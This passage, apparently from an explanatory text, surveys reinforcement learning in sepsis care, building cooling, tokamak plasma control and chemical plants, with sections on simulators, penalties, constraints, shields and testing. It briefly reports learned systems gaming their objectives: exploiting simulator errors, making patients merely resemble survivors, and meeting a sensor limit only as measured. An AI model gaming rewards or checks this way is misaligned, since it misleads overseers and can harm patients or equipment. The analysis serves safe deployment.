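A fall in risk from 40% to 25% halves the odds of death and gives a reward of 0.69, while a rise from 40% to 57% doubles the odds and gives −0.69. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last estimates of risk, so a program gains nothing by letting a patient get worse and then better. But the total doesn't reflect whether the patient lived. A separate reward for survival can correct this. Without it, the program can earn rewards by making patients resemble survivors, for example by raising their blood pressure, even if this doesn't help them.

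In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues proposed the more cautious goal of identifying treatments to avoid, rather than the best treatment. These are treatments likely to lead to a *dead end*, a condition from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. One network learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for survival, without discounting. A value of −0.8 for a treatment means that an estimated 80% of patients will die even with the best possible care afterwards. The safety rule then allows a policy to choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. A second network, trained with a reward of 1 for recovery, provides a check.

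Using the records to warn against a treatment is less ambitious than using them to find the best one, but the warnings can still be wrong. If doctors give a drug mainly as a last resort, it may appear to lead to dead ends that patients were already approaching. Estimating how patients would do with the best possible care afterwards also requires values for treatments that doctors may rarely have given.

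### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in *JAMA*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add vasopressin, another vasopressor, if blood pressure stays low. The data covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. According to a summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), 3,608 of these patients were in the training set and the rest were for validation.

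Choosing when to start one drug is much simpler than choosing among 25 combinations of doses every four hours, so more patients are likely to match the recommendations. The model still differed a lot from the doctors. Lesnick, in a review for the medical site JournalFeed, reports these figures:

| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median time of starting, after the onset of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
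| Norepinephrine dose at the start, in µg/kg/min | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the model were less likely to die in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of the other patients died, this ratio would mean that about 35% of those whose treatment agreed with the model died.

CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* reports this as a benefit of starting earlier. The study can't establish that, because nobody assigned patients to follow the model. The researchers adjusted only for differences they had recorded, and an unrecorded difference wouldn't have to be very large to explain the remaining association. By a formula that VanderWeele and Ding published in 2017, a favourable feature could explain it if the feature were about 1.5 times as common among patients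 whose treatment agreed with the model and reduced the risk of death by a similar factor. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

Earlier randomised trials are another reason for caution. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by a site that appraises intensive care research, notes that vasopressin did not significantly reduce deaths in those trials. The trials didn't test the model's rule for choosing when each patient should start the drug, so the rule could still be useful. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings, where they could test the rule properly.

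### How doctors use imperfect advice

A hospital would probably use such a program to advise doctors, so its effect depends on what they do with the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that finds similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under each of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment.

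Off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients estimated the program's value at 2.97 points above the original doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But in cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, the estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors' (interval −4.21 to 1.83). The program may have been better or worse than the doctors in these cases, but its advantage was significantly smaller than in the others. One possible reason is that unusual patients have few close matches. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues had warned in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (2018) that methods based on similar patients perform poorly for uncommon conditions.

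Sivaraman and colleagues then gave written descriptions of complex cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. They randomly assigned each physician to receive one kind of advice, and gave no advice on one case. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
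| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone. When it was poor, they often chose a nearby treatment instead, such as the next level of fluid, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. But bad advice still influenced them. They chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase wasn't significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

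No kind of advice significantly improved decisions compared with no advice. Listing treatments to avoid led to significantly worse decisions than giving a single recommendation. The list didn't come from Fatemi and colleagues' method, so the experiment doesn't test how well that method identifies dangerous treatments. But the result suggests that accurate warnings may be of limited use if doctors mainly want to know what to do instead, as 23 participants said they did. The experiment measured agreement with experts on written cases, so it can't show whether any patient would have lived longer.

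### What a trial adds

A randomised trial assigns patients or hospitals by chance to care with or without the program, so on average the two groups are similar even in features that nobody recorded. The comparison also reflects what happens after the program makes a recommendation, such as doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice.

If the AI Clinician could cut deaths from 16% to 8%, a trial with about 255 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a more believable fall, from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 in each group. A trial that large is expensive, but a smaller one could easily miss a benefit or harm of that size.

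Trials are easier when a wrong decision does little damage. In the REINFORCE trial, which Lauffenburger and colleagues published in 2024, a program chose text messages to encourage people with diabetes to take their medication. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether they took it, so the program could learn by trial and error from real patients. Among 60 people assigned at random to receive these messages or none, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). This is evidence that the intervention as a whole helped, but the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the learning, because the control group received no messages.

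### Questions for a hospital

A hospital considering such a program can start with questions it can answer from documents and old records alone, and stop if an answer is bad.

1. **What result did the program learn from?** Survival to discharge, survival for 90 days and recovery without serious disability can favour different treatments. The AI Clinician learned from 90-day survival, but its test on other hospitals had to use deaths in hospital.

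2. **Would the program have had the same information at the bedside?** The AI Clinician's records dated laboratory results from when staff took the sample, so the program sometimes used results that doctors were still waiting for. Clinicians should also list what they consider when they choose a treatment, and check whether the records include it.

3. **How many past patients received the recommended treatment throughout?** The hospital should ask for this number separately for its most severely ill patients, along with how long the matching patients stayed. A large database doesn't help if only 25 patients match.

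4. **How well do obviously bad policies score?** If giving no treatment, or choosing treatments at random, does well in the same evaluation, a high score for the program means little.

5. **What does the program recommend for the sickest patients?** Specialists should read individual recommendations, especially where the program would withhold treatment or differs most from normal practice.

6. **Does it work on this hospital's live data?** Staff can run it in the background without showing its advice to the doctors treating patients. Komorowski and colleagues had to exclude 331 of 459 intensive care units from their test because the records were too incomplete, and a hospital with similar gaps may get unreliable advice.

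7. **Do doctors make better decisions with it, including when it is wrong?** Simulated cases can answer this without risk to patients, provided some of them contain bad recommendations.

8. **Do patients do better in a randomised trial?** The trial should compare the program with the hospital's usual care, count harms as well as deaths, and have rules for stopping early. If the program goes into use, someone has to keep checking its results, because treatments and patients change and the records it learned from do not.

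## Controlling plants and machines

A program that learns from survival gets one result per patient, but sensors in an industrial plant can show every few minutes how much energy the equipment is using and how far each temperature is from its target. Designers of industrial controllers therefore mostly use dense rewards. A plant also has no final win to reward, because its owners want it to keep running. The yes-or-no event is usually a failure, such as an emergency shutdown or a reading above a safety limit. AlphaZero could lose millions of games while it learned, but shutdowns in a factory have to be rare, so the controller has very little data about the events that matter most.

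### Cooling buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that ran the cooling at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The reward was minus the energy used in those five minutes.

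Switching everything off would maximise that reward, so the program also had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 limits on later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the chilled water.

The team had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from the existing controller, which followed fixed rules. Many settings never changed in these records, so neural networks trained on the records learned to predict energy use from the conditions and ignored the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing settings. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. They eventually trained only on data that the program had collected itself, although the old controller had supplied about ten times as much. A program that learns from patient records can't fill gaps in its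 data by trying something new.

Each day the team retrained ten networks on all the program's data so far. At each step, the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded any that the networks predicted would break a sensor limit. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, after adding a margin for uncertainty. One time in twenty, it tried a promising option for which the networks had less certain predictions.

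The building's own control system checked every command. It took over if the program broke a limit by too much or found no permitted settings, and someone at Trane, which supplied the system, then had to switch the program back on. The designers also used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers ran, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks could not predict nearly that far ahead.

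To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The program used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and broke the sensor limits about as often as the old rules did. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which reduced the load on the chillers.

This is a good comparison, because both controllers ran the same equipment in similar conditions. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, and the tests took place between seasons, so savings over a whole year could be lower. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the test, though, which made them harder to beat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. It also doesn't accept Google's data-centre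 cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one used there. A controller that looks only 15 minutes ahead closely resembles ordinary predictive control, so it is hard to decide whether to count it as reinforcement learning.

### Shaping a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically conducting gas, away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to control TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

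At every step, the reward measured how close the plasma was to its target position, shape and current. It turned each error into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores in a way that favoured improving the worst one. The only binary part of the signal was a large negative reward, given when the simulated plasma or coils went outside certain limits and the episode ended.

Training usually took one to three days, using an actor–critic method and 5,000 simulators running in parallel. The value network had a memory and nearly three times as many adjustable numbers as the policy. Only the policy had to run on the real machine, where it had 50 millionths of a second for each decision.

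A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the learned policy, which received no further training. In the first test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its shape, well within the researchers' aims of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. When the researchers specified only the position and current, the policy produced a less elongated plasma, which is easier to keep stable. Some small errors persisted, and the researchers warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma.

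In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues worked on reducing those lasting errors and shortening training, and tested the improved policies on TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) extended the approach to a second tokamak, where the policies reached their targets from the first experiment without extra tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists related work on three Chinese machines, some of it only in simulation.

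It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning will become the usual method for controlling tokamak plasmas. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) also achieved precise plasma shapes on the TCV tokamak, using a neural network controller that was designed differently. The paper leaves routine use to future work.

### A distillation column in Japan

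Almost all the evidence for the third case was published by the companies involved. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, announced that a reinforcement learning program had run a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Operators had been adjusting two of its valves by hand because conventional automation couldn't compensate for changes in the weather.

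The companies describe the aims of the reward but don't give its formula. The program had to keep the liquid in the column near a target level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa trained it in a simulator built from the plant's design data. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Yokogawa vice president says the training took about 30 learning trials. The plant kept its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown system.

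The goal was at least 30 days of control without operators stepping in, and the companies report that every product made during the 35 days met the standard. Yokogawa (2023) then claimed almost a year of stable operation, with steam use and carbon dioxide emissions 40% lower than under manual control, and the plant's owner formally adopted the program. The 40% reduction is weaker evidence than the savings in the cooling study, because the companies compared the program with earlier manual operation and don't describe alternating the two.

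It is also unclear how well the program handles changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new, more stable version was put into use after that shutdown.

In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco began using several such programs at a Saudi gas plant, in the unit that removes acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that, in initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. These are also company figures, from an unfinished evaluation. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its plant control system that supports "AI control", with sales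 starting on 19 November 2026. The term may cover more than reinforcement learning, and the launch doesn't show how often such controllers fail.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator lets a program make mistakes safely, but every simulator has errors, and training tends to find the ones that raise the reward. Suppose a plant has 1,000 possible settings that all use the same amount of energy, and a simulator's estimates are typically off by 2%, independently for each setting. The setting that looks best will appear to save about 6.5%, though it saves nothing. The same kind of selection made a treatment look perfect because the five patients who received it happened to survive.

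A policy can also learn to produce errors in the simulator. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim, keeping those that swam fastest. Lehman and colleagues recounted in 2018 that some of them twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulator's calculation of movement built up and propelled them at impossible speeds. Sims used artificial evolution, but reinforcement learning can find such flaws too, as the box-surfing seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek did. A factory controller that relied on such a flaw would lose its advantage on the real equipment and might damage that equipment.

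A common remedy is to randomise the simulator. Degrave and colleagues picked new values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and distribution of current at the start of each episode, from ranges based on experiments, and didn't give these values to the policy. A policy that worked at only one resistance would score badly in most episodes, so training favoured policies that worked across the whole range.

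Randomising helps when the designer has the right equations but is unsure of the numbers in them. It doesn't remove a flaw that every version of the simulator shares. Changing the weight of the boxes in hide-and-seek, for example, wouldn't have stopped players from moving in mid-air. Randomising also gives no assurance that a policy will work outside the chosen ranges, and very wide ranges can make the policy too cautious or the task impossible.

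TCV had a fault that randomising the simulation did not cover. When the current in a coil changed direction and the policy set too low a voltage, the power supply could get stuck and deliver no current. The simulator included delays and random offsets in the power supplies, but not this sticking. Degrave and colleagues changed the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when a current changed direction. They could do this only because they knew about the fault. The DIII-D work also suggests that missing physics matters, because its controllers seemed to depend heavily on whether the simulator reproduced changes in properties such as the plasma's temperature, as well as its magnetic shape.

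Training a simulator on a plant's records doesn't avoid the problem. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a version of Yokogawa's method in which deep learning generates the simulator from two years of process history. If the operators never tried some combination of settings in those two years, the simulator's prediction for that combination is only a guess.

### Putting a price on a shutdown

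Even with a perfect simulator, the designer has to decide how bad a failure is. Suppose that running a plant harder earns 1 extra unit of reward an hour but adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a shutdown each hour, and the designer sets the penalty for a shutdown at 1,000 units. The added risk lowers the average reward by 1,000/2,000, or 0.5 units an hour. Running harder still gains 0.5 units an hour overall, so the best policy does it all the time and causes about 4.4 extra shutdowns a year.

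If a shutdown is really as bad as losing 1,000 units, this is the right decision. If the plant's manager would never accept four shutdowns a year, the penalty was too low. Any penalty above 2,000 would change the decision, but a very large one causes a different problem. The next table assumes that normal running earns 4 units an hour and has a 1 in 200,000 chance of a shutdown each hour.

| Penalty for a shutdown | Plant switched off | Normal running | Running harder |
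|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.995 | 4.495 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 3.985 | 3.485 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −1 | −500 |

With a penalty of a million, the best policy is to switch the plant off. The right penalty depends on risks that the designer usually doesn't know and that can change with the weather or the age of the equipment. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for their cooling limits, partly because small breaches were acceptable.

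A penalty also has no effect until the failure occurs in training. In 1,000 hours of running harder, there is about a 60% chance that no shutdown occurs. If none does, a program trained only on those hours would learn that running harder has no downside, however large the penalty. Large penalties are more useful in a simulator, as in the tokamak work, because simulated failures damage no equipment and training can include many of them.

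### Setting a limit instead

*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer state how many failures are acceptable and leaves the price to the algorithm. The task becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected cost, and d is the limit. In the example, both can be hourly averages, with a cost of 1 for each shutdown. A limit of one shutdown in 10,000 hours means that d = 0.0001.

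A common way to solve this uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise

J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

and after each round it updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

If the policy causes more shutdowns than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty for each shutdown increases. If it causes fewer, λ falls, though never below zero.

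In the example, the multiplier λ starts at 0 and the policy runs the plant harder all the time, which causes about five times the permitted number of shutdowns, so λ rises. Once λ passes 2,000, normal running becomes the better choice, shutdowns almost stop and λ falls. The best policy within the limit runs the plant harder 19% of the time, but a simple algorithm may keep switching between doing so all the time and not at all. The policies can then meet the limit on average even if the last one, which the designer installs, causes about five times the permitted number of shutdowns.

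If the algorithm finds the best policy for each λ and measures the costs accurately, in a problem like this one the average over its policies approaches the best result the limit allows. This guarantee doesn't cover the training period, when the policy may break the limit often, or any particular hour afterwards. A policy that exactly meets this limit still causes nearly one shutdown a year. If training took place in a simulator, the result applies to the real plant only to the extent that the simulator models failures accurately.

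### Blocking forbidden actions

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before it reaches the equipment and replaces any it doesn't allow. Alshiekh and colleagues showed in 2018 how to build a shield automatically from a formal statement of what must never happen and a model of what the plant can do.

A shield has to act before the system becomes unsafe. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 litres, fills at up to 4 litres a minute and has an inlet valve that takes three minutes to close. Up to 12 more litres can flow in while the valve closes, so the shield has to start closing it when the tank reaches 88 litres. The tank will then never overflow, whatever the learned policy does.

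That is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average, but it depends on the model being accurate. If a surge in pressure raises the flow to 5 litres a minute, the tank reaches 103 litres and overflows. The guarantee also requires that the plant starts in a safe state, the shield works, and a safe action is always available.

A shield can enforce some limits outright, but others require a prediction. In the cooling program, Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 limits on settings, because the program can check a setting before sending it. The 24 limits on later sensor readings held only if the networks' predictions were right. The limits sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted settings. The engineers then had to work out which limits they needed, because the facility managers had never had to write them down so precisely.

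Even a limit that always holds may apply only to a sensor's reading. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. This saves energy and is safe if the main sensor is correct, but if that sensor reads too low, the water can pass every check while being too warm.

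A policy trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks, so removing the shield later can be dangerous.

### Testing for rare failures

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

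A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

The next table treats each hour of operation as a trial.

| Operation without a failure | Hours | 95% upper bound on hourly failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 840 | 1 in 280 |
| One year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,920 |
| 3.4 years | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

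A 35-day trial can show that a controller works, but it is too short to establish that serious failures are rare. The policy that runs the plant harder and causes more than four shutdowns a year would have about a two-in-three chance of completing 35 days without a shutdown.

The real bounds are weaker than these, because neighbouring hours are alike. A month of mild weather contains 720 hours but gives almost no information about how the system would perform in a heatwave. The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so each version made only about 300 decisions. Confidence in such a system has to come mainly from the parts that don't change, such as the checks on its commands and the fallback controller.

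A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the bound then applies only to failures in the simulator. Testers can find some faults much faster by searching for them, as the adversaries did with KataGo, but a search that finds nothing doesn't provide a failure rate.

### From simulation to limited operation

Designers can reduce the risk by introducing a controller in stages, starting in a simulator, where its mistakes do no damage. The simulation includes varied conditions and deliberate faults, such as a stuck valve or a drifting sensor.

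The next step is to compare the policy with the plant's history. Yokogawa and the plant's owner checked what their program would have done during past problems at the plant. They then gave it live data and asked experienced operators whether its instructions made sense. The policy has no control over the plant at this stage, so the test can reveal strange commands but not how the plant would respond to them.

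After that, people can carry out the commands themselves, which gives them a chance to refuse a command. Operators at the Japanese plant typed the program's valve settings into the control system before the program had direct control. Manual entry is practical only where decisions are slow. Nobody could approve 10,000 voltage changes a second, so a program controlling a tokamak has to go straight from simulation to short experiments.

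Direct control should begin with a small part of the plant, a narrow range of settings and a fallback controller that can take over at any moment. At the Saudi gas plant, Yokogawa added one subsection at a time and left the existing interlocks in place, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions.

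The fallback needs testing too, because it starts from whatever state the policy has left the plant in. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each change of controller from their comparison, since the effects of the previous controller could carry over. If a plant can get into serious trouble within that time, the fallback has to take over while the plant can still recover.

Operators also need to know when to use the fallback. During the 35 days in Japan, some phoned their manager to ask whether they could stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The program turned out to be working well, but an operator can't always tell an unfamiliar good decision from the start of a failure. Operators should therefore have clear limits that tell them when to intervene, and be able to switch to the fallback without asking permission. After retraining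 the policy or changing the equipment, engineers should repeat the earlier stages before they restore full control.
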